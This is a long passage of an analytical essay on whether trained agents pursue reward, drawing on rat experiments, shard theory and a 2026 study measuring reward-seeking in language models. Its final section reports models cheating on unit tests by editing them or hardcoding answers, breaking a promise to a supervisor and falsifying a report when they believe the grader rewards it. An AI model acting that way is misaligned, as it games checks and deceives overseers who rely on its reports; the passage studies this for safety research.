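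Turner's description fits a short search, while Branwen's fits a long one. Branwen's argument also depends on known rules, which games provide and life mostly doesn't. AlphaZero has the rules, so it can establish with certainty who would have won an imagined game. Someone choosing between two careers can't look ahead to a final score. Even a program that searched chess completely would only be looking for a won game. No branch of the tree represents seizing the computer that records the results, so a program can optimize the reward criterion perfectly without pursuing the reward signal.

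### An agent and the editor of its desires

Byrnes starts from planners, as Branwen does, but reaches a conclusion closer to Turner's. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes imagines a simple "demon" that edits the desires of an agent that begins with none. The agent learns how the world works and carries out whichever plan it finds most desirable. The demon, which doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, compares how desirable the agent found an event with the reward that came with it. If the two differ, the demon adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about.

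In technical terms, the desires are a value function and the demon is a rule such as temporal-difference learning. In Byrnes's example, an agent assigns 10 points of desire to an event that brings a reward of −5. The error is −15, so with a learning rate of 0.1, desire falls to 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. If the event is a party and every party is equally bad, desire is still slightly above zero after ten parties and drops below zero after the eleventh. Until then, an agent that values an evening at home at zero will keep going out.

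An agent that could query its reward function about an imagined party would have stayed at home from the start. Byrnes assumes that the agent can't do this, and that it learns what the reward function does only by observing it in action, just as we find out whether we enjoy a film the second time by watching it again. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximizes reward, but the part that plans is trying to satisfy its desires.

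Dickinson and Dawson's results with rats fit this account. Thirst made the rats work harder for sugar water only after they had drunk it while thirsty. Until then, they seem to have planned using a learned estimate of its value that nothing had corrected.

However, the difference between what an agent desires and what its reward function favors may not last. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes separates learning facts from learning desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only what a person believes, while trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a desire. As long as the second kind of learning continues, it pulls desires toward whatever the reward function favors, even where that function is mistaken, so with enough experience the agent that wanted to go to parties ends up wanting what the function rewards.

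An agent can prevent this by avoiding the experience. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes people as refusing an addictive drug because their value function rates it as bad, even though their reward function would rate it as good. Some people even change the reward to match their values. For example, some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

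This gives Turner's claim a firmer basis for agents that plan ahead, which can keep a goal other than reward if they control what they experience. A program in training often lacks that control, because the engineer chooses the situations it meets and can include ones it would have avoided.

### Are human preferences the critic's values?

If plans depend on a learned value function, our preferences might simply be that function's outputs. One such proposal borrows from actor-critic methods, in which a policy (the actor) chooses actions and a value function (the critic) evaluates how things are going. The proposal treats the dopamine system and the brain areas that send it input as the critic. On this view, when someone who values freedom thinks of a plan that leads to it, their critic raises its estimate.

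The proposal goes well beyond the evidence, most of which concerns animals waiting a few seconds for food or drink. One hint that the critic handles more than that is that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to early information about a coming drink, even when the information can't change what the monkey gets. But the size of the dopamine response depends on recent experience. Four food pellets cause a much smaller response in an animal that has lately received ten than in one that has never had more than four. If preferences worked like this, they would not form a fixed scale.

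A common objection is that heroin would excite anyone's reward system, yet most people don't prefer heroin. The objector concludes that preferences must come from a person's history and be stored in the actor, and that someone who examined only the reward circuitry would get them wrong.

The heroin example shows that preference differs from reward, but not that it differs from learned value. Someone who has never taken heroin has a value function trained on other things, including what they have read and seen of addiction. That function can assign taking heroin a very low value, and it would change only after the person had taken the drug and experienced the reward. So a defender of the proposal can agree that the reward circuitry would misrepresent the person's preferences, but hold that the value function would not.

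Habits are a harder case, because someone who drives to the office on a day off has acted without consulting any estimate of how good the trip would be. Some neuroscientists go further and argue that in many choices the brain computes no values and instead learns directly what to do, much as the two-action robot learned its preferences. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that this would not get rid of value, because policy-gradient methods can choose an action without an explicit value but still rely on value in learning. The philosopher Aronowitz holds in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither expected future value nor the immediate reward of an outcome is a complete account of what we value.

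Language models may also contain something like a critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The network needed less than 1 percent of the model's "neurons", meaning single numbers in its internal state. They call the ones it needed value neurons. They also found a small set of what they call dopamine neurons, whose activity tracks how much each paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer.

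When Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of value neurons in one early layer to zero, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 75 to 37 percent. Removing the same number of random neurons caused no such drop. Scores on two tests of factual recall barely changed, so the damage was not general. But Xu and colleagues warn that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity, whose removal could disrupt reasoning for other reasons. The experiments also don't show whether the model picks its next step because it expects that step to raise its value, since it could track value without choosing steps for that reason.

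### An innate judge at the moment of choice

In the salt experiment, the lever attracted the rats while its cached value was still negative. This rules out the simplest form of the critic proposal and means that cached value, like reward, is not the motive.

A second version of the desire-editing picture in Byrnes's 2021 essay allows for this. In it, the demon trains dozens of separate predictions about a plan instead of a single desirability value. These include whether the plan will lead to eating and whether the body should tense up. The innate circuits Byrnes uses to explain the salt result then evaluate the plan based on these predictions and the body's current needs.

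The mere thought of eating a salty cracker can bring a reward when the body is short of salt, which weakens the assumption that a planner can't consult its reward function. *Reward Function Design* describes the same effect in social life. Someone who realizes that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels the reward at that moment, though nothing new has happened outside the brain. So a brain can consult its reward function about some things, provided that the innate circuits recognize the subject and the learned predictions about it are correct.

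Partly for this reason, the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh dislikes applying the term "reinforcement learning" to brains, according to a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). The term suggests that reward is in the environment, but a brain would have to build it from its own internal signals.

The rats' innate circuit is evidence against the idea that the reward function only trains an animal and plays no part in its choices. At first sight, it also makes the rats the exception that Turner allows, an agent that evaluates predicted outcomes by a reward criterion. But the circuit evaluates salt. If it responds to the prediction of salt in the mouth, it would not favor a plan that set off the brain's reward signal without any salt. The reward function can therefore help select the goal while the goal itself is salt, just as AlphaZero's goal is a won game.

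### When inferred values train cached ones

Planning may also affect what the brain stores. Once an animal has learned to expect a reward, the reward prediction error on the way to it should disappear. Yet dopamine in the lower striatum often climbs steadily as a trained rat or mouse approaches a goal. A 2026 model explains these ramps by combining two estimates of value. One is the ordinary cached value. The other is inferred from a mental map, by taking the reward that the animal expects at the goal and discounting it for the distance still to go. The model calculates the error as

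δ = r + γV_mixed(next) − V_cached(now)

where V_mixed is the average of the two estimates. The animal's best guess about the next place thus includes what it has inferred, but the prediction that the error corrects is the cached value alone.

Suppose the reward at the goal is 1 and γ is 0.9, so that the inferred value is 0.9 one step from the goal, 0.81 two steps away and so on. Early in learning, the map is already good but every cached value is still zero:

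| Move | Inferred value of the next place | δ early in learning | δ when cached values have caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 steps away to 3 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0 |
| From 3 steps away to 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0 |
| From 2 steps away to 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0 |

The error rises with each step toward the goal, and the ramp flattens as the cached values catch up. Recordings are consistent with this. In mice that ran back and forth between a large reward and a small one, the ramps faded over many sessions and returned when the researchers swapped the rewards. In a maze, finding a reward at a goal made the next ramp to that goal steeper, even when the rat came by a different route, which step-by-step learning along a single path can't explain. In simulations, the model also learned faster than ordinary temporal-difference learning. The ramps may have other explanations, including that dopamine there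 represents value itself. Silencing the path from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons could settle the question, because the model predicts that this will abolish the ramps.

If the model is right, an animal's inferences train its cached values alongside reward. A corridor can become attractive because the animal has worked out that it leads to food, before step-by-step learning has passed any value back from the food to the corridor. Turner's account would then have to count these inferences among the things that build an animal's motives. But the inferred values still come from rewards the animal has found at the goal, and the model has no term for hunger or thirst, so it would fail at the salt lever for the same reason ordinary temporal-difference learning does.

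### Reward as evidence about value

So no single thing in the brain does everything that reward does in a textbook. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) calls this the puzzle of reward. Whatever corresponds to reward in us has to supply the signals that update our values, so it must be simple enough to be innate. It also has to be what we ultimately try to obtain, so it must be worth pursuing.

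On one view, reward is the innate signals produced by things such as food, sex and injury. These signals can drive learning, but they make poor goals. If they were our goals, science and love would be worth pursuing only as a means to more of the signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. On another view, reward is reaching the goals we hold for their own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children do well. Those goals are worth pursuing, but we have to acquire them, and if we do so by learning, we must already have had some way to tell which goals were better.

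De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals drive learning by providing evidence about a separate quantity, called basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to obtain. De Font-Reaulx compares this to sight. Light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. On this view, a pleasant taste is likewise evidence that a food is good, and an agent that produced the signal artificially would only be deceiving itself.

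The mathematics of learning hardly changes. Suppose a food has a basic value of 1, and the signal it causes is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 1.5, equally often. Temporal-difference learning averages out the noise and settles around 1. But if the signal is consistently wrong, the estimate stays wrong. A sweetener with a basic value of 0 that always causes a signal of 1 ends up with a learned value of 1. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent for which healthy eating is what matters but sugar causes the signal.

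People can sometimes correct such errors by thinking. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without a new reward signal. But the number matters only to a person who already thinks that eating so many calories is bad, and that opinion must also come from somewhere. If it came from earlier reward signals, then reflection only weighs some of those signals against others, and an agent whose signals were all misleading in the same direction could never find out.

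The salt-starved rats are hard for the proposal to explain too, since all their evidence about the strong salt was unfavorable. The proposal could still explain their behavior if the rats were born expecting salt to be good for a body that lacks it, or if seeing the lever set off a new, favorable signal once their bodies had changed. Both ideas are plausible, but neither follows from treating reward as evidence.

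De Font-Reaulx and Turner agree that an agent does not pursue the signal it learns from, but they disagree about what it pursues instead. For de Font-Reaulx, a love of science and a taste for donuts are both estimates of the same quantity, and further evidence can correct either one. Turner sees them as separate products of a person's history, with no common quantity that they could estimate wrongly.

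## Can values built by past reinforcement explain wants that were never reinforced?

Turner's view that a love of science and a taste for donuts are separate products of a person's history comes from shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022. The theory tries to explain how a brain born with a few simple rewards comes to care about so many things. The salt experiment challenges it because the rats approached the salt lever even though nothing had ever rewarded them for doing so.

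### A baby and a juice pouch

CHAI traces shard theory to reinforcement learning and to predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. Pope and Turner make three assumptions. First, the local wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, so a newborn has to learn almost everything. Second, the brain gradually builds a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next and correcting its mistakes. Third, innate circuits deeper in the brain release rewards that strengthen the thoughts leading up to them.

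"Random" allows for some innate structure. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope says that genes shape the cortex before birth and fix some circuits exactly, but that this structure contains little information about behavior.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. Suppose an innate circuit releases a reward when the tongue detects sugar and the baby is hungry. The baby happens to pick up a pouch and sip, and the reward strengthens whatever led to the sip. The baby develops a simple reflex to grab a pouch when one is in front of it. At this stage, it can't go after a pouch behind its back.

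Later the baby has a rough model of the room, including things it can't see. One day it turns around, sees the pouch and grabs it. The reward now strengthens the baby's tendency to turn around when there is juice behind it. After many such steps, the baby begins to plan in a crude way, favoring movements it predicts will bring juice into view.

A juice shard consists of all the influences that grew out of the juice rewards. It is strongest in situations like the ones in which it formed. When several shards are active, each increases the chance of choosing plans that lead to its own object, which Pope and Turner compare to bidding. A baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither, so learning eliminates this behavior. As in the pizza story, the juice shard favors plans that lead to juice, not plans that set off the sugar circuit.

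Pope and Turner call any such influence on decisions a value, so a fondness for donuts counts as one. They use the fact that values depend on context to explain some familiar puzzles. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give what the shoes cost to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that this is because people learned to care about children mostly face to face. Someone avoiding sweets may also avoid the sweets aisle, which makes sense if seeing sweets makes them want sweets more.

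These explanations all come after the fact. To show that the theory rules something out, Pope and Turner make up the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid, and argue that it must be false because no history of rewards would produce that effect. A reader replied that such a history isn't hard to imagine, since sunflowers might remind people of calm places. Pope and Turner also mention an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their explanation of why people stick with failing projects.

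The idea of bidding has some support from biology. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet writes that in the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate parts of the brain specialize in tracking prey, fleeing and other behaviors. Each sends a signal to the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. The strength of a signal depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. This supports the idea that influences compete, but not the idea that reinforcement created them.

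### What can the genome point to?

Pope and Turner assume a few simple rewards rather than a long list of innate values. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes can't build most of the values on such a list. By analogy, suppose an engineer wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably have a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't tell before training where that concept will be or how the network will encode it. So the engineer can't write code in advance that reads the AI's estimate of how many trees there are.

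The same problem arises with genes and a cortex that starts out random. Genes can't connect a fear circuit to the concept of death, because the neurons that will come to represent death can't be predicted. Turner applies the argument to thoughts about family, status and cheating on a partner. The senses are an exception, because they connect to the brain in predictable places. For example, genes could attach a crude face detector to the nerve cells of the eye, and the detector could trigger a reward at the sight of a cute face.

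Concepts might still end up in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that people blind from birth also care about others, even though their brains are organized so differently that a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. Turner first gave a 4 percent chance that genes can access several interesting mental events, raised it to 8 percent after talking to Richard Ngo, and lowered it to 3 percent after reading arguments from the 1950s against treating behavior as innate.

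That confidence seems too high. One commenter suggests that a circuit could find the concept of a tree, without having its location specified in advance, by storing a few compressed examples of trees and looking for the neurons that respond to them most strongly. A later reviewer points out that circuits for fear and hunger evolved before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals these circuits produce. The thought of an armed stranger can therefore set off an ancient fear response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts this way.

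The salt experiment provides such evidence for something less abstract. Genes can't specify a response to a metal lever in advance, but if Byrnes is right about the rats, an innate circuit can respond to one once the rats have learned that it predicts salt.

### The rats, one result at a time

Shard theory fits Balleine's finding that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes cites a 1982 finding by Adams that longer training can make such behavior even harder to change, so that rats keep pressing even after the reward has lost its value. We would expect this if every reward strengthens the pressing itself. But any theory of habit predicts the same thing, so this is weak support for shard theory in particular.

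The same full rats seldom opened the flap to get the food. Opening the flap had led to food even more directly than pressing the lever had, so if reinforcement alone drove the rats, they would have kept doing both. Pope and Turner could answer that fullness weakens a food shard. They already use this idea to explain why people who have just eaten tend to choose fruit over candy for a later day, even when they know they will crave the candy by then. But the theory doesn't explain why fullness would make the rats open the flap less without also making them press the lever less.

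Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats fit this explanation better. They worked harder for sugar water only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. The cage had no lever then, so they had never been rewarded for pressing one while thirsty. They had to combine a learned liking for sugar water when thirsty with what they later learned about the lever. A shard connected to a model of the world could do that, as with the baby that turns around for juice, but a set of reflexes couldn't.

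The theory, at least in its simple form, fails to explain how the rats responded to the salt lever. If they had a salt shard at all, it should have made them less likely to approach the lever.

Motherhood raises a similar problem. In many mammal species, females without young avoid pups or even kill them. Pregnancy changes the brain, largely through hormones, and a new mother grooms and cares for her first litter immediately. Something has to make her approach the pups in the first place, even if the hormones make contact with them rewarding and she learns the rest. A reader raised this case and the salt result in a comment on Pope and Turner's essay, and one reply granted that both count against a version of the theory that contains only reinforcement and prediction.

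### Can the theory absorb the salt result?

The best defense of shard theory starts from the theory's second assumption. A rat can learn that the lever predicts salt just by predicting what comes next, without being rewarded for approaching it. A defender can then explain the rat's rush to the lever in two ways, which have very different consequences.

One is that the state of the body is part of the context. A shard could learn to avoid salt in general but approach it during a shortage. The trouble is that the rats had no chance to learn this in the experiment. Suppose their tendency to approach depends on two learned weights:

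tendency = w₁ × (lever present) + w₂ × (lever present during a sodium shortage)

Each input is 1 when the description is true and 0 when it isn't. In simple learning rules, a weight changes in proportion to its input. There was never a shortage during training, so the second input was always 0 and w₂ never changed. If training brought w₁ to −1 and w₂ started at 0, the tendency during the shortage is still −1. If w₂ started at a random value, some rats would be drawn to the lever and others would be repelled even more, but there would be no reason to expect the group as a whole to move toward it.

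So this explanation works only if the rats had already learned the value of salt from their ordinary food. Byrnes thinks an innate response is more likely.

The other explanation is that an innate circuit judges the predicted taste by the body's present need. Pope seems open to this. In a 2022 reply to a critic, Pope cites Byrnes's idea that genes determine which bodily experiences the brain predicts, while learning determines how it predicts them, and describes this as a way for genes to point to parts of a learned model of the world. The reward circuit in the juice example also takes hunger into account, but only after the baby has tasted the sugar. To explain the salt result, the circuit has to respond to a predicted taste, and its response has to affect the choice directly.

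This saves the theory, but if every want with a suitable history is attributed to reinforcement and every other want to an innate circuit, no want could count against it. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, a defender of the theory replied that the best way to test it is to test its assumptions, because different histories can produce almost any set of values.

Turner's argument about the genome makes the reply testable. If innate circuits can respond only to the senses, the body and close predictions of these, then sudden new wants should be limited in the same way. Suppose one lever delivers salt and another delivers a token that rats can trade for salt in a different room. A sodium shortage should draw them to the salt lever immediately, but to the token lever only after they have traded a token for salt while short of sodium. If they went for the tokens before that, neither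 reinforcement nor a simple innate circuit would explain it, and we would have to conclude that they were planning from their present needs.

To find out whether the attraction to the salt lever itself comes from earlier learning, researchers could repeat the salt experiment with rats raised in two different ways:

| Experience before the lever training | Prediction if earlier rewards built the attraction | Prediction if an innate circuit supplies it |
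|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food, with some slight sodium shortages | The rats approach | The rats approach |
| No shortages, with sodium delivered to the stomach so that they don't taste it | The rats stay away | The rats approach |

Raising the second group would be difficult, since even milk contains sodium. If the rats approached, they could not have learned to do so from earlier rewards. If they stayed away, the result would be harder to interpret, because the unusual upbringing might have prevented their sense of taste from developing normally.

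### Do heritable values count against it?

Pope was answering Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who thinks shard theory treats the mind as too close to a blank slate. Miller argues that genes can build hearts and spines without access to a finished one, because evolution keeps the genes that happen to build better ones, and he sees no reason values should be different. Pope replies that the difficulty is location, not complexity. A heart forms in a predictable place, but a hardwired circuit has to find a concept that learning may have put anywhere.

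Miller's main evidence is that people's values are heritable. A 2015 analysis of twin studies found an average heritability of 49 percent across 17,804 traits, and Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40 percent. Heritability also often rises with age, as it does for intelligence, from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Miller thinks heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience shapes the rest.

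Pope accepts that genes may account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, but expects them to work partly through rewards, which can differ between people and continue throughout life. The usual definition of heritability helps to show why this is a reasonable answer:

heritability = variation associated with genetic differences / total variation

Suppose genes set the reward of company at 1.5 for half of a population and at 0.5 for the other half. Everyone starts with no interest in company and learns its value with a learning rate of 0.1, as in the tone example in the first section. All other influences on people's interest in company add a constant variance of 0.25.

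| Encounters so far | Learned value, reward 0.5 | Learned value, reward 1.5 | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 1.44 | 48% |

Everyone in this population learned to value company, yet the value is highly heritable, and its heritability increases with experience. Conversely, if every rat has the same innate circuit for salt, the circuit's heritability is zero because it doesn't vary. Fuentes and Bird (2022) are more skeptical, arguing that heritability is only a correlation, that it doesn't measure the contributions of nature and nurture, and that human culture makes it a questionable tool for understanding behavior.

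Miller's figures therefore don't refute shard theory, though they rule out a version in which everyone has identical rewards and only upbringing matters. Pope also overreaches when he replies that most of the brain must be learned because the genome has only about 3 billion base pairs. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a short computer program can generate far more data than it contains. The genome's size limits what it can specify, but doesn't by itself show that learning supplies the rest.

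Miller argues more persuasively that researchers should ask what a motive evolved to do before deciding that people learned it. For example, a reader asked how simple rewards could make people jealous when their partner laughs at someone else's jokes. The respondent admitted not knowing, then suggested that people might learn this jealousy from their culture or from painful experiences of being left alone. That explanation is possible, but the theory did not predict it.

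Another critic, trained in cognitive science, finds shard theory incomplete as an account of humans. Rewards like those in the juice example account for only part of human learning. People also imitate others, learn from what others tell them and deliberately override their urges, as when someone on a diet reaches for juice and then remembers to take water. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their essay leaves out imitation, culture and moral reflection. They would probably describe the diet as another shard, which makes plans with less sugar more likely. But this wouldn't explain how a person can adopt a diet after reading one article, before the diet has led to any reward.

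The same critic doubts that a dog's brain would develop human values even if the dog had a person's experiences. A defender of shard theory replied that the theory doesn't predict that it would, because innate differences would still shape the dog's values by making different smells and foods rewarding and some human skills impossible to learn.

### Which human values resemble the salt appetite?

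The human wants most like the rats' appetite for salt should be those the body has its own detector for, such as thirst, hunger and the need for warmth. A change in the body can strengthen these wants within hours and make a person want something they used to dislike. Sexual desire probably belongs in this group. Byrnes suggests that in a rat that has never mated, the idea of mating can be enough to trigger an innate response that makes it mate.

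The body has no such detector for careers, political causes or favorite mathematical problems, so a bodily shortage won't suddenly make someone want them. People have to learn to value them, even if genes influence which ones they end up with. A person's politics, for example, may be about 40 percent heritable.

Many human values combine both kinds. Byrnes gives the example of someone whose heart races because their crush is about to walk in and ask them out. If the crush had instead told them to find a proper job first, they might be checking the spelling of a cover letter two months later, still motivated by the hope of a relationship but without a racing heart.

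People may have bodily responses to more distant events than rats do. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes accepts that some bodily predictions in humans reach further than Dickinson's watermelon story suggested. Once Dickinson had gagged on the fruit, even a distant plan to eat it would probably have turned his stomach. If so, human plans depend more on innate responses than the rat experiments suggest.

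Christiano's two examples against Turner, the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed, also seem to mix innate and learned influences. Someone backing away from a cliff edge may be relying on an innate response to heights, but a person who writes a will is acting on a concept of death, and genes probably can't specify where the brain stores that concept. A mother's attachment to her newborn may owe a lot to hormones, as it does in other mammals, but her hope that the child will become a doctor depends on what she has learned about doctors.

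## Do trained AI models act on past reinforcement or on what they believe is rewarded?

A language model has no hormones or appetite for salt, but what it pursues can still change from one conversation to the next. This can happen even though its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed while people use it, and usually no reward signal reaches it. Its answers depend on its context, meaning the prompt and the rest of the conversation, and on what it learned during training, which includes a good deal about how engineers grade models like it.

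When such a model cheats on a programming test, there are at least two possible explanations. Reinforcement may have strengthened the cheating itself, so that the model cheats whenever a situation resembles the ones it trained on. Or the model may do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the belief is accurate, so researchers have to change the belief to tell them apart.

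### What could play the part of "wanting"?

The sodium shortage changed how much an expected taste was worth to the rats without changing which taste they expected. An instruction can do something similar to a language model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research gave models short programming tasks along with a note that two parties preferred opposite styles of code. When they also instructed a model to satisfy one party above all else, it mostly adopted that party's style. The model's weights had not changed, and it had received no reward for either style. In the terms of the *Reward Bases* model, the instruction changed how much each party's preference counted without changing what the language model knew about those preferences.

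The analogy has limits. The rats' response to a salt shortage was probably innate, whereas a model follows instructions because earlier training taught it to. So when a language model seems to acquire a new want on the spot, that want still depends on a disposition it learned in training, as Turner would expect. A model also has no needs that grow over time and fade once satisfied. And "wanting" can lead an addict to seek a drug despite expecting little pleasure from it, but it is unclear whether a language model has a separate process that could oppose its own predictions in this way.

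### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns only choices, so it would include the robot with two stored numbers that presses the button almost every time. That robot is not reward-seeking in the newer sense, because it has no beliefs about a grader. The newer definition is broader in other ways, since it allows for degrees and covers graders outside training, such as one that scores a test or monitors a model in use.

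To change a model's beliefs, the researchers finetuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. Another language model wrote thousands of fake news articles, memos and textbook chapters set in a world where some claim was true. The model under study then learned to predict the text of these documents, much as it had earlier learned to predict ordinary text. "Belief" here means only that the model can report the claim when asked and act on it.

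The claims mostly concerned harmless choices of programming style. For example, a programmer can build a list with a loop, which takes several lines, or with a "comprehension", which takes one. The documents described which style someone preferred but never showed an AI model adopting it, because a model trained on such examples might have imitated them regardless of anyone's preference.

Early trials gave misleading results because the researchers gave a model only one party's preference. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which a fictional European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns which style a grader rewards might infer that users want that style too, and adopt it for their sake.

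The main experiments therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and another copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each party. The researchers then compared how often the two copies wrote comprehensions:

gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

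The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that follows the users. Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent. A general tendency to write comprehensions would have raised both shares equally, so it can't explain the 40-point gap.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original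 model, which already favored the grader.

### The rise over o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They used four checkpoints, or versions saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve o3's abilities. None had received safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of style, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

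On average, the gap in favor of the grader grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional European law. The estimated probability of a rise was close to 1 for all three pairs. For the pairs without a grader, it was 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98, and the gaps changed much less. This suggests that training did not just make the model more responsive to whichever party it had read about.

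The results varied somewhat around the average. In tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.17. The results also come from a single training run of a model that newer ones have surpassed.

The later checkpoints might also have scored higher because they mentioned the documents more often. On ten of the task sets, the latest checkpoint mentioned a preference from the documents in about 11 percent of its longest chains of thought, compared with about 1 percent for the earliest. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model had recalled a preference correctly, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair that included the grader. But this left very little data, since at most 1.1 percent of the earliest checkpoint's answers qualified on each of those ten sets.

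The checkpoints rarely mentioned the preferences of users, leadership or the law in their chains of thought, although they could usually state them when asked directly. The models seem able to know a fact without being motivated by it, like the goal-tracking rats, which knew that the lever predicted food but did not approach it.

One version of gpt-oss-120b shows the difference more clearly. After training to please OpenAI's leadership, it learned that the leadership preferred loops and the European law required comprehensions. When the researchers asked what the law required, it answered correctly only 27 percent of the time. In many of the wrong answers, it recalled the law correctly in its chain of thought but then gave the leadership's preference. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about the law, it answered correctly almost every time. The model had learned the fact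 in both cases, but its training to please the leadership affected how it used that fact.

### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice with more at stake than programming style. In one copy of a checkpoint, they instilled the belief that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy, they swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. Each copy then had to write a program that it could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It then had to either break the promise or leave the program unfinished.

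| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The last column compares the odds of breaking the promise. For the late checkpoint, the odds were 87 to 13 under one belief and 9 to 91 under the other, a 68-fold difference. Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of this kind of ratio for their results on programming style because percentage points are misleading near the ends of the scale, where a rate of 95 percent can't rise by more than 5 points however strong the effect.

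In one example the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then predicted that the grader would mark an unfinished program as a failure, so it made the promise and broke it.

Such large differences are unlikely to be random noise. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. When the researchers repeated one finetuning experiment five times on a smaller model, using mostly the same documents each time, the rates stayed within six percentage points of each other.

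The late checkpoint had already broken the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing changed little. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. Past reinforcement may have given the checkpoint a habit of finishing tasks, which the new belief then overrode. Or the checkpoint may have been acting on a belief all along, since graders of coding tasks usually do reward finished work. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the behavior was sensitive to what the model believed about its grader.

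The documents also described situations much like the test, so the model did not have to generalize far. Højmark and colleagues then tried a different task, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators. Again, the two beliefs led to a large difference in behavior in the late checkpoint and a small one in the early checkpoint.

### A habit of cheating or a wider aim?

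If reinforcement only strengthens particular tricks, a model that has learned to cheat on tests should be no more responsive than before to whether its grader prefers loops in code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train two models to program, which made it possible to test this prediction. Both models were rewarded for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program works, and both learned to pass by editing the tests.

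Højmark and colleagues took the models that had been trained to cheat, along with the original versions, and finetuned them all on the same documents about programming style. The average gap in favor of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b was changed more deeply by the training.

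The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the cheating models had no obvious reason to connect editing tests with choosing between loops and comprehensions. The result therefore suggests that training on hackable tests taught them something more general, such as to find out what the grader rewards and supply it. Other models that cheat may not have learned this. A model could instead learn to skip difficult tests by reflex, and the much smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 suggests that models differ.

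Finetuning on documents also had side effects. Afterward, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the tests only 2 percent of the time, no more often than the original. But it still passed an impossible test in 39 percent of attempts, compared with 16 percent for the original, usually by writing the expected wrong answer into its own program. A fixed habit of editing tests doesn't easily explain why the model kept cheating after it had mostly stopped editing them.

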